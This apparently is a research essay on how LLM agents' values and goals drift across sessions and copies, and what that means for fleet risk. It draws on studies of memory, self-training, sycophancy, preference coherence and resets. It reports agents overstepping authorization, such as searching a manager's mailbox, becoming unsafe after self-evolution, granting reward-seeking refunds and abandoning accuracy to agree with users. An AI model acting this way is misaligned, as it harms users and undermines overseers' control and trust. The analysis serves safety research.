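Moving between GLM and Gemma changed compliance by 3.3 points, and moving between DeepSeek and Gemma changed it by 2.5. Both changes counted as drift, although the 95% interval for the second began at just 0.1 and Kang and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Moving between GLM and DeepSeek changed compliance by 0.7 points, which was too small to distinguish from noise.

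Asking the agents about their values would not have revealed this, because every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules before every scenario, even when it had no persona or memories. Instructing an agent to stay true to its documented identity after its model was changed made no significant difference.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the files or the model had more influence, by checking whether the new model with the files behaved more like the old agent or more like itself without them. In a move from GLM to Gemma, the files seem to have had more influence. Gemma scored 97.1% with the files, which is closer to the old agent's 93.8% than to the 91.2% Gemma scored without them.

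But Gemma was 2.6 points below the old agent without the files and 3.3 points above it with them. The files changed Gemma a lot without making it any more like the agent it replaced. This test shows how sensitive a model is to its files, but not whether the files carry an identity from one model to another.

The researchers also wrote the memories themselves, so the test is weak evidence about end states that an agent reaches on its own. A better test would start with two runs of MicroVerse in which the same character had ended up with different self-descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and another model would each continue from both sets of files, with repeats. If agents with the same files stayed alike whatever the model, the end state would be stored in the memory, and it could be a run-specific lock-in that survives a change of model. If agents on the same model became alike whatever their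 files, the model would be pulling them to a shared attractor.

### Repeating what worked before

Many agents retrieve similar past tasks from memory and use them as examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when the retrieved task closely resembled the current one, the agent's output also tended to resemble the old output. They call this experience following.

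The resemblance isn't proof of copying, because similar tasks often have similar solutions. Xiong and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment, with a driving agent. They retrieved the same past tasks but replaced the agent's own solutions with correct ones, and performance improved immediately. When the agent saved all its work, the gap between the two versions widened over time, so errors in memory were causing new errors, which were then saved to memory too.

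Xiong and colleagues compared several rules for managing memory in three agents, mostly using GPT-4o mini. The first agent wrote code to answer questions about health records, the second planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks on a network. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| What the agent saves | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
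|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Work that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, with selective deletion | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Work that passes a check against the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, with selective deletion | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Selective deletion removed a record after the agent had used it a certain number of times, if those tasks had gone badly on average. This helped all three agents when the check on their work was accurate. The deleted records often came from tasks that looked similar to the current one but needed a different solution. When a language model did the checking, deletion made two of the agents worse, because the model sometimes misjudged good work and this caused useful records to be deleted.

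Combining this rule with one that deletes rarely used records shrank the health-records agent's memory from 1,012 records to 248 while raising its success rate to 42.9%. The effect of memory on behaviour therefore depends more on which records the agent keeps than on how many.

These experiments measured task success rather than values, but the same mechanism could change an agent's values. Suppose a memory starts with 50 cautious decisions and 50 reckless ones, and the agent copies one at random on every task. If the agent saves every result, the memory behaves like Pólya's urn, and the share of cautious decisions settles at a level that varies from run to run.

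Now suppose a checker saves 90% of the cautious decisions but only 60% of the reckless ones. The cautious share rises to about two-thirds by the time the memory holds 600 records, and to about three-quarters by 1,800. Given enough time, it approaches 100% in every run, whereas without selection each run would lock in its own share. If the checker instead saved reckless decisions slightly more often than cautious ones, the cautious share would approach zero in every run.

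In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used a program that searches for better ways to organise an agent's work on coding tasks. The best version it found generated three answers and chose between them. This version refused only 5.6% of harmful coding requests, compared with 36.3% for the original. They found that the selection step could unintentionally favour a more detailed answer, which was often more dangerous when the request was harmful.

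They also tested agents with memories in which a questionable shortcut had earned good feedback. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply. Across seven models, an average of 71.8% of responses were unsafe with such memories, and none were without them. Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide independently lowered the average to 51.4%. The researchers had written the same slanted histories for every model, so the models' shared shift toward unsafe responses came from the memories.

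In a longer test, a customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5 72B built its own memory over 100 rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings.

An accident apparently triggered the change, which suggests that events particular to this run locked the agent into its new behavior. In another run, the agent might have met that customer in round 10 or not at all. But if customers generally reward refunds, the agent would eventually learn the same lesson in most runs, and only the timing would be random. Repeating all 100 rounds many times from an empty memory would show whether some runs never collapse.

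### Training on their own experience

Shao and colleagues also studied models that change their own weights. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from whether its solutions work. They tested four models from the Qwen2.5 family before and after this training, along with a Llama model trained on planning tasks that a language model had generated. All five models were less safe after training.

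To track the decline, the researchers trained two of the Qwen models again for 200 steps and tested them on harmful requests every 10 steps. The share of safe replies fell gradually, in contrast to the sudden collapse in the customer-service agent. After training on its own problems, one of the models gave safe replies 59.5% of the time. Additional safety training raised this to 62.75%, still below its starting rate.

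The decline happened even when the self-generated problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. This may be because solving coding problems never rewards a model for refusing, so nothing maintains its earlier caution while the weights change.

The different models therefore moved in the same direction. Shao and colleagues also retrained two of them, and each model's safety fell in both the original developers' training run and the new one. This is reasonable evidence of directional drift, but two runs are too few to measure how much runs of the same model vary, and a downward trend over 200 steps doesn't show whether the runs would settle at the same level.

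A fall in safety can also look more directional than it is. In another of Shao and colleagues' tests, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder summarised lessons from its work over three rounds, without changing its weights. It refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests at first, but only 54.4% with these lessons in its context. Because the initial rate was so close to 100%, even undirected changes would lower it in nearly every run, as with trading agents that began near the limit of their score.

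*SEABench* (2026) raises the related objection that comparing agents before and after they evolve doesn't establish that self-evolution caused a particular failure. The coding agent's fall of 45 percentage points is far too large to come from chance in the 160 test requests. But chance may have decided which lessons the agent wrote down, and a different set might have done less damage. Measuring that would require repeating the three rounds from the start, not just the final test.

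## When a convergent end state counts as a goal

If nearly every run of a model ends in the same state, the model might be pursuing that state as a goal, or it might have a habit of output that leads there one reply at a time. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom without having that as a goal. Watching more runs won't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same ending.

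The explanations differ in what they predict when circumstances change. A marble stops at a ridge in its path, whereas a mouse heading for food goes round. Four marks would favour a goal over a habit:

- The end state appears across tasks that have little in common.
- The agent gives something up for it, such as money, accuracy or success at its assigned task.
- The agent finds new means of reaching it when the usual ones are blocked.
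- The agent resists its removal, for example by hiding it or by saving notes that would restore it.

No single mark is enough to show that an end state is a goal. A verbal tic, for example, also appears across tasks. Returning after a disturbance is the test for an attractor, but it isn't on the list because a marble pushed up the side of a bowl also rolls back without having a goal. To resist removal, an agent has to act against whoever or whatever is about to change it.

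### The marks in four cases

| End state | Appears across tasks | Gives something up | Finds new means | Resists removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiritual bliss | In about 13% of one set of audits, rarely in a later set | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Default persona | Yes, though it varies with the subject | Not tested | Not tested | No sign of it when instructions restored a character |
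| Agreement with users | Yes, on facts, stereotypes and personal advice | Yes, accuracy | Indirect evidence | Not tested |
| Rival goal in trading agents | Not tested | Yes, the assigned goal | Not tested | Not tested, but most newer models switched goals after an edit to their prompt |

Opus 4 abandoned its role when it left a criminal scenario for Buddhism, but nobody measured whether it lost anything by doing so. The exit experiment is more informative because copies of Opus 4 that could end the conversation usually left before the spiritual phase began, even though they could have stayed without losing anything.

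A model that drifts from an assigned character towards its default persona breaks its instructions, but this could happen simply because it is bad at staying in character. If it preferred its default persona, it would have some reason to ignore reminders. But reminders slowed the drift, and the model returned to playing the character Paul whenever his description was repeated.

The clearest example of sacrifice is a model giving up a correct answer to agree with a user. A model that doesn't have the correct answer gives up nothing by agreeing, but many of Tang and colleagues' models still had it in their reasoning when they abandoned it. Nobody has varied what is at stake, for instance by telling the model that a wrong answer would harm the user, to see how much accuracy it would sacrifice to agree.

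The trading agents also gave up measurable profit, since low-emission stocks grew more slowly. But profit mattered to them only because their instructions made it the goal, and the messages contained reasons to give it less weight.

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between two questions and then answer the one they chose. The models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 Elo points, which means that such a question would be chosen over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. This avoidance might be a new means of pleasing users. Wang and colleagues suggest that training has suppressed open flattery and that sycophancy now takes this less obvious form.

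However, they didn't stop a model from flattering users and then check whether another behavior replaced the flattery. The aversion also appeared in all 20 models, including the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, so it may have existed alongside flattery all along.

The informal self-play experiments of February 2026 came closer to blocking a usual route to the end state. Copies of GPT-5.2, which tended to end up designing systems, were told not to. Their conversation began normally, but by turn 22 it contained a full branching decision system. When they also had to talk about climbing, they stayed on the subject but diagnosed chains of failures much as an engineer would. This could be a new means to the same end or a style that GPT-5.2 brings to everything.

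### How a tendency could become a goal

An end state that isn't yet a goal might become one through consolidation, in which a passing tendency becomes a stable goal that the agent acts on across situations. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) argues that lasting memory makes this possible.

The process begins when a new belief changes what an old value implies. Herd gives the example of a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. The child may already have disliked hurting animals, but now this affects what they eat. An agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems. If it saves that conclusion, it will apply its training differently in every later session. An agent without memory would lose the conclusion when the conversation ended.

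Herd suggests that an agent that examines its own beliefs and values might make them more coherent, a process he calls "value crystallization". This could continue until the agent reaches reflective stability, where further reflection no longer changes its values. Herd leaves open whether this end state would depend on the agent's particular history (run-specific lock-in) or be predictable from its starting state (a shared attractor).

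There is some evidence that learned beliefs change behaviour. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent came to associate refunds with good ratings, and it could have become unsafe without any change in its goal of getting good ratings. The evidence that reflection fixes values is much weaker. Herd mentions chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and long conversations between models that produced radical statements, but he calls these signals noisy and hasn't tried to reproduce them. Ng and colleagues' desert agents rewrote their characters after reflecting, but the researchers haven't checked whether the agents kept their new promises.

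Reflection doesn't have to end in coherence either. An agent could resolve one contradiction and create another, or add a new rule after each bad experience. Herd's argument needs some reason why reflection would lead an agent to stable goals.

### Does drift in goals have a direction?

One possible reason agents converge is that they become more rational. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (Krueger, 2019) discusses the thesis that AI systems increasingly choose actions for their consequences as they become more capable. If this were true, agents that start out quite different would come to pursue goals in similar ways, though not necessarily the same goals.

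Krueger doubts the strong version. A system that learns to classify images could raise its score by making the test easier, but in his experience such systems don't seem to do this even when they can. He suspects that self-improvement has limits, and that an agent can be beyond some of them only if it started there.

In the comments on *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, Steven Byrnes compared the possible sets of goals and inclinations to a flat plain with dangerous zones scattered across it. The convergent rationality thesis would add a basin with consequence-driven agents at the bottom. Byrnes saw no force pulling agents in any such direction. He thought drift was closer to a random walk, and dangerous because a step in any direction could end in one of the zones.

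Another commenter, dxu, replied that some changes are more likely than their opposites. Suppose an agent is certain that 51 is prime and cannot change its mind. When it designs a successor, it has no reason to build in this certainty, since it expects any intelligent system to reach the same conclusion. The successor then discovers that 51 is 3 × 17, which permanently removes the error.

Preferences can disappear in a similar way. If an agent strongly dislikes a particular long string of characters appearing on paper, others can blackmail it by threatening to print the string. The agent would do better, by its own standards, to build a successor that didn't care. Byrnes accepted this exception and added others. For example, some kinds of preferences may be more likely to win when an agent's preferences conflict. Random changes should also favour goals that many different programs could implement.

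These arguments assume an agent that can already plan ahead and redesign itself, which none of the agents in the drift experiments did. Still, some of the drift in those experiments had a direction. GPT-5 mini leaned towards privacy when it wrote code, and models whose characters had faded moved towards the default persona. But these tendencies seem to come from training and context, and they don't make the models more rational. Two copies of Claude exchanging single emoji are no better at pursuing consequences than they were at the start of the conversation, so directional drift doesn't have to lead to the kind of agent that Krueger describes.

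### Ending up somewhere without preferring it

A conversation could reach an end state if every reply moved slightly towards it, even though the model wouldn't choose that state if it could compare it with others. Similarly, a person can finish a bowl of crisps without wanting to because each crisp makes the next one tempting, though they might notice they were full if they stopped to think. The exit experiment with Opus 4 fits this explanation.

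Someone who buys the same crisps every week probably wants them. Similarly, a theme that a model keeps returning to would look more like a goal if the model chose it before a conversation had built up any momentum. Wang and colleagues tested something like this. They collected 400 essays from 20 models, which could write about anything they liked, and a labelling model classed 84% of the essays as contemplative. Common topics included memory, attention and silence. From these essays, they derived 20 "leisure" questions that would prompt similar answers, then had the models choose between these and 180 real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions, often by hundreds of Elo points.

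So momentum doesn't fully explain the contemplative themes. However, a language model helped write the leisure questions, while people wrote the real ones, and the models generally preferred well-written questions. Their apparent preference for contemplation may partly be a preference for polished writing. Having a model rewrite the real questions in the style of the leisure questions could test this.

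The theme was also less common outside writing. When the models had free time with a web browser and a command line, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made mathematical pictures and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. If contemplation were a goal these models shared, we might expect more of them to use their tools for it.

### Do models have coherent preferences?

A goal implies a preference for one outcome over others, so it matters whether models' choices fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They combined answers from repeated questions with the options in both orders. They then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average value μ and a spread σ, and the chance of choosing x over y is

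P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is worth 1 point more than y on average and both have a spread of 1, the model chooses x 76% of the time.

A good fit means that the choices look as if they come from a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Larger models made more coherent choices, but some of their rankings were ones no developer would have wanted, such as valuing AI systems above humans.

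Coherence alone doesn't show that a model cares about anything. If a program always picked the alphabetically first option, its choices would never form a cycle.

Critics also doubt that such measurements capture a stable property. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which examines tests of models' cultural values, cites evidence that small changes in wording can affect answers more than differences between preferences do. This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' result, because an average over many answers can be stable even when single answers are not. But an agent at work usually faces each choice only once, in one wording.

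Wang and colleagues also found fewer cycles in more capable models when the models chose between tasks that they then had to start. Part of this trend reflects a tendency to pick options by their position. Excluding the models that did this most weakened the correlation between capability and cycles from −0.67 to −0.60 for the Quora questions. For professional tasks it was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero with 13 models. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

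These comparisons are all between different models, so they don't show that one agent's preferences become more coherent as it works and reflects, which Herd's argument requires.

A preference can be stable and still easy to change. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between assets with different expected returns and risks, and found stable attitudes to risk. They then used fine-tuning, a further round of training, to set one open model's risk aversion close to whatever level they wanted.

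Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They ranked outcomes by each of seven models' preferences, and the rankings predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the entry won. Other models compared the entries without knowing what was at stake.

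| Prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks highly | Winning funds one it ranks low | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Urges the model to do its best | No such plea | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Winning funds a harmful cause | No sponsor | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

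The models could clearly write better, but a preferred outcome didn't make them do so. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives had no measurable effect. The harmful causes did have an effect, and Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. A deliberately trained value may therefore influence a model's work more than a preference that shows up only in its choices. Alternatively, a harmful cause may simply distract the model from the writing.

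This is good evidence that a coherent ranking needn't motivate effort, but it doesn't rule out goals of other kinds. The sponsor was fictional, and a model might have treated the prize as irrelevant to the writing. Zhou and Ackerman also tested preferences about the world, such as which lives to save, rather than the end states that drift produces. Someone could adapt the experiment by offering a model 30 turns of open-ended conversation with a copy of itself if its essay won.

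### What nobody chose

Calling a convergent end state "a goal nobody chose" requires checking both that it is a goal and that nobody chose it. The second check needs as much care as the first, because people can choose a cause without choosing its effects.

Developers choose the default persona, but not everything that follows from it. Anthropic did not intend the bliss state, but if Scott Alexander is right that it grew out of Claude's friendly character, it was a side effect of something Anthropic did intend. Once a developer has measured a side effect and releases a model that still has it, the developer has accepted it, and "nobody chose it" is no longer quite accurate. Nobody chose the bliss state when it first appeared, but it has few of the marks of a goal.

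The trading agents' rival goals had obvious advocates in the simulation, whose messages the experimenters wrote. People other than the fund manager's employer chose the new goal. The same is true when a coding agent follows a comment planted in its files.

Sycophancy results from many people's choices and can arise without any of them wanting it. A rater who prefers the more agreeable of two answers is choosing only that answer, and might reject a general policy of agreement if someone described it. Sycophancy also has more of the marks of a goal than the other three cases, since it appears across tasks and models give up accuracy for it. It therefore comes closest to a goal nobody chose, although each user supplies the opinion the model ends up agreeing with.

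Wang and colleagues apply a similar description to models' dislike of tedious work. When models could choose between a short and a long version of the same task, they chose the short one more often if the task was sorting words than if it was writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. This preference has no obvious source in training, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. But Wang and colleagues couldn't test base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. Models may have learned the dislike from text in which many people complain about tedious work. It would then have come from training even though nobody chose it.

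Run-specific lock-in fits "nobody chose" better than any shared attractor does, because nobody's choices explain where a particular run ends. If one copy of an agent becomes generous with refunds and another becomes strict, their shared training can't account for the difference. The developer chose a design that lets early accidents affect later behavior, and a customer gave one refund a high rating, but neither chose the outcome.

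No one has tested whether such an outcome is also a goal. If the company had withdrawn the refund tool, Shao and colleagues' agent might have stopped immediately, which would suggest a habit. If the agent had started issuing vouchers instead, and had written itself a note to keep doing so after its next update, it would have been pursuing a goal that no one gave it.

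## How the patterns differ in risk

Whether or not an end state counts as a goal, anyone running many copies of an agent needs to know how many of them will end up somewhere harmful. Suppose a company deploys 10,000 copies that all start at 0 on some trait, each with its own memory, and that any score above 20 is harmful. The simple models of drift, with noise of 1 point per session, predict these numbers of harmful copies:

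| Model | Session 25 | Session 100 | Session 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Under 1 | 230 | 1,590 |
| Constant bias of 0.1 | 2 | 1,590 | 8,410 |
| Attractor at 30, pull of 5% | 7,070 | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Attractor at 5, pull of 5% | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 |

Under a random walk, about 2.3% of copies are above 20 at session 100 and about 16% at session 400. The share keeps rising very slowly towards one half. Because some copies fall back below 20, the share that has been above 20 at least once is larger, at about 4% by session 100 and 30% by session 400. These larger figures matter more if a copy can do permanent damage in a single session.

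Convergence is dangerous or protective depending on where it leads. With an attractor at 30, nearly every copy ends up above 20, whereas with an equally strong attractor at 5, a given copy has about a 1 in 700,000 chance of being above 20 at any one time.

Run-specific lock-in can look like a random walk at first. If each copy drifts at random for 100 sessions and then stays where it is, about 230 copies are above 20 at session 100, just as in the random walk. At session 400, the same copies are still above 20, and no others are.

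### What testing can find

One long trial is enough to reveal an attractor that all copies of an agent share. If the attractor is at a score of 30, a single copy tested for 100 sessions will score about 30, and so will nearly all the others. Some loops converge so fast that a short trial would be enough. In *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced chains of words, and both reached "ATTITUDE" within two steps from any starting word. But a short trial can miss a slow attractor. After 10 sessions, copies drifting toward 30 average only 12, and about 1 in 1,000 scores above 20.

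The rare copies that drift far at random are much harder to detect. A developer would need about 130 trials of 100 sessions each for a 95% chance of seeing at least one copy of the random walk end above 20. With trials of 25 sessions, she would need about 95,000 trials.

Measuring how quickly the copies spread apart would take less work. With thirty trials of 25 sessions each, she could estimate the spread to within about 13%. If the walk continued in the same way, she could then predict that between 1% and 4% of copies would be above 20 at session 100. The prediction would fail if the walk had a bias too weak to notice in 25 sessions.

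With run-specific lock-in, testing a copy after it has settled is a good guide to that copy's future but a poor guide to other copies. Under a random walk, a test result goes out of date even for the copy tested. A copy that scores 0 at session 100 has a 12% chance of scoring above 20 at session 400.

Conditions can also affect whether separate runs agree. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) had groups of 20 Claude Opus 4.8 agents repeatedly choose among 16 positions. One position gave a fixed bonus, while a separate reward increased towards a peak at another position. The agents gathered together in all 72 runs. When the bonus exceeded the peak reward, all 24 groups settled exactly on the bonus position. When the two rewards were comparable, the random seed determined where a group went.

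The agents were also paid for sharing a position with their neighbours, which encouraged them to gather. These were interacting groups following incentives in their prompts, not single agents whose goals had drifted. Still, a developer who tested only with a large bonus would see every group agree and wouldn't learn that a smaller bonus could split them.

### When copies fail together

Two fleets can have the same expected number of harmful copies but very different risks. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2.3% chance that her agent has an attractor at 30 and a 97.7% chance that it has one at 0. The expected number of harmful copies in the long run is about 230, the same as for the random walk at session 100. The actual number would nearly always be between 200 and 260 if the copies followed independent random walks, but with the attractor either almost none or almost all of the copies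 would be harmful.

Researchers call a related problem algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises an argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that when many institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated, so having several decision-makers no longer helps. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to every decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisy, independent judges would.

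Having copies check each other is useful when they drift independently. Suppose three copies vote on each decision. If they follow independent random walks, 2.3% of individual copies are harmful at session 100, but harmful copies form a majority on only about 0.15% of panels. By session 400, they form a majority on nearly 7%. Voting does not help if all the copies are near an attractor at 30.

Panels could combine models from different developers, whose copies ended self-play in different ways, but their errors may still overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found across three datasets that more accurate models make similar mistakes. The overlap is hard to measure because it depends on how often independent models would agree anyway. Two models may fail the same question because it is difficult. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that estimates of excess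 agreement can almost disappear depending on how this baseline is chosen.

### Resets

Restarting a copy with its original context and notes removes any drift stored in them, but not changes to its weights. If the company restarts every copy after 10 sessions, the average for copies drawn toward the attractor at 30 never rises above 12. The spread of the random walk never exceeds 3.2, so practically no copy reaches 20. But each restart also deletes memory that made the agent useful, such as what it had learned about a client's business. Restarting less often preserves more of that memory, but without a restart, the average for copies drawn toward 30 passes 20 by session 22.

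Regular restarts can make lock-in worse. Suppose each fresh copy settles within 10 sessions, and 2.3% of them settle somewhere harmful. If the company restarts all its copies every 10 sessions, about 60% of its 10,000 positions will have held a harmful copy at some point during 400 sessions, compared with 2.3% without restarts. Restarting only the harmful copies would work much better, if the company could identify them. One round would cut their share to about 0.05%.

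In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) estimated the benefit of selective restarts for ordinary task failures, using about 7,000 runs in which 22 models tried 108 tasks, usually three times each. In 22.5% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The failed runs moved away from the set of tools that successful runs typically used, but the difference became clear only late in the run.

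After one unusual tool call, the chance that the next call would also be unusual was 22.7 percentage points higher. Lee interprets this as drift that reinforces itself, although an agent that called one unusual tool several times in a row would produce the same pattern. Lee estimates that restarting the one-third of runs that had strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. Nobody has made a similar estimate for agents whose goals have drifted.

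A gentler correction could leave the memory intact. Suppose reminders pulled every copy 5% of the way back to 0 each session. The spread of the random walk would level off at 3.2. The attractor at 30 would move to 15, because the two pulls would be equally strong, and only about 1.5% of copies would be above 20. Real reminders may be weaker than this, since they slowed the loss of assigned characters but didn't stop it.

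### Systematic and inconsistent failure

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistently models fail when they attempt the same task many times. They divided the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", which runs from 0 for fully consistent errors to 1 for errors with no consistent direction.

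The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs to fix, and questions about risky AI behaviour, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. That was enough for stable estimates of bias and variance, but 30 attempts have only about a 50% chance of including a failure that happens 2.3% of the time.

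In every setting, incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficult questions also take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues compared the longer and shorter halves of the attempts at each question. The longer half was again more incoherent, though about equally accurate. However, some questions may have one wrong answer that takes a sentence to justify and several that take a page. Long attempts at those questions would vary more even if long reasoning didn't make the model less consistent.

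Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent and perhaps less so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that their ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

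Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The critique *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the measure ignores how large the errors are. A model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance counts as highly incoherent, but this reveals little about whether it is dangerous. The critique also disputes the results on model size, noting for example that incoherence fell with size in the Gemma 3 family on four of five groups of questions. It adds that the smallest networks missed the lowest point because they lacked ability, not because they aimed at the wrong target.

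The 10,000 copies show why size matters. If the target is 0, all of the random walk's error is variance, so its incoherence is 1. With the attractor at 5, about 71% of the error is bias, so the incoherence is 0.29. By this measure, the attractor's errors are mostly systematic, but only the random walk produces harmful copies.

Lock-in on goals that differ between runs also counts as variance. If every copy of a model settled on a different goal and pursued it relentlessly, incoherence would be near 1, as long as the goals averaged out. Each copy would still be consistent over time, and its failures wouldn't look much like industrial accidents. In a reply to the critique, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The researcher distinguished this from the similarity of a model's errors within a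 single transcript, which the experiments didn't measure.

Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. They worry that where such a mismatch exists, bias could come to dominate as models improve. Sycophancy probably comes from such a mismatch, so their results provide little evidence about how agreement with users will change in more capable models.

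Models can overstep their authority quite consistently when they repeat the same task. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks. Each task had a permitted route and a tempting shortcut, such as searching a manager's mailbox to write a better email. The three worst models overstepped in 55–61% of runs. On tasks where one of these models overstepped at least once in four attempts, it did so in about 83–86% of attempts on average. If every attempt at every task had carried the same independent risk, the figure would have been about 60%.

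These models therefore tended to overstep on the same tasks each time. But Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to be tempting, and each task lasted a single session. An agent that searched a mailbox may have been willing to do so from the start, so the repeated failures don't show that its goals changed.

Of the model-task pairs in Lee's data with at least one failure, about three-quarters failed all three times, so consistent failure was more common than mixed results. Many of these models probably lacked the ability to do the task, which is a different problem from having the wrong goal.

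### How independent the copies are

The random-walk calculations assume that nothing pushes all the copies in the same direction. But copies may read the same news, receive the same software update or share a memory store. Suppose such shared events account for half the variance in each session. On average, 2.3% of copies would still be above 20 at session 100, but the number of harmful copies would be about 23 if the shared events had cancelled out by then, and nearly 2,000 if they had added up to a push of 14 points.

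Copies may also influence each other directly, as different models did in Ko and Geiping's debates. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during an evaluation, though METR did not measure drift.

If copies work in groups of 20 and the members of each group converge, as Qian's did, 10,000 copies behave like 500 independent ones. The expected number of harmful copies stays at 230, but its standard deviation rises from 15 to 67. Deploying more copies therefore adds less safety than it seems to. Testing copies in isolation won't show how strongly they converge in groups.

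### Which pattern is worse

When copies share a harmful attractor, their effects add up. In a random walk at session 100, some copies have drifted up and others down, so the sum of all 10,000 scores is typically only about 1,000 points from zero. With an attractor at 30, the sum is 300,000. Trading agents that drift independently may buy what others sell, but agents drawn to the same attractor may all sell the same stocks at once.

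Directional drift is worse than random drift only if the attractor is harmful, developers miss it or leave it in place, and the harm grows faster than the number of failed copies. The harm could grow this way if, for instance, no healthy copies remain to take over the work.

Random drift and lock-in are worse than an attractor if a single harmful copy can do severe damage. With independent random walks, at least one of the 10,000 copies is almost certain to be above 20 at session 100. For the developer who gives a 2.3% chance to an attractor at 30, the chance of having any harmful copies is also about 2.3%. If a disaster requires half the copies to fail at once, the attractor is worse, because it still leaves a 2.3% chance of disaster, while the random walk makes one practically impossible.

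This view also assumes that the copies run for a long time without resets, and that nobody can find the few harmful ones before they act. Its supporters can argue that testing helps more against a shared attractor, because developers can find it and train the model away from it. But developers don't always remove the tendencies they find. Sycophancy was well known before ChatGPT-5, which still rarely pushed back against delusions.

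Which kind of drift is riskier may depend on what each copy can do. If 10,000 customer-service agents can each issue only small refunds, a shared tendency to be too generous would cost far more than a few copies that drift a long way from the rest. But if each agent can delete a hospital's records, even one that drifts far enough could do unacceptable harm.
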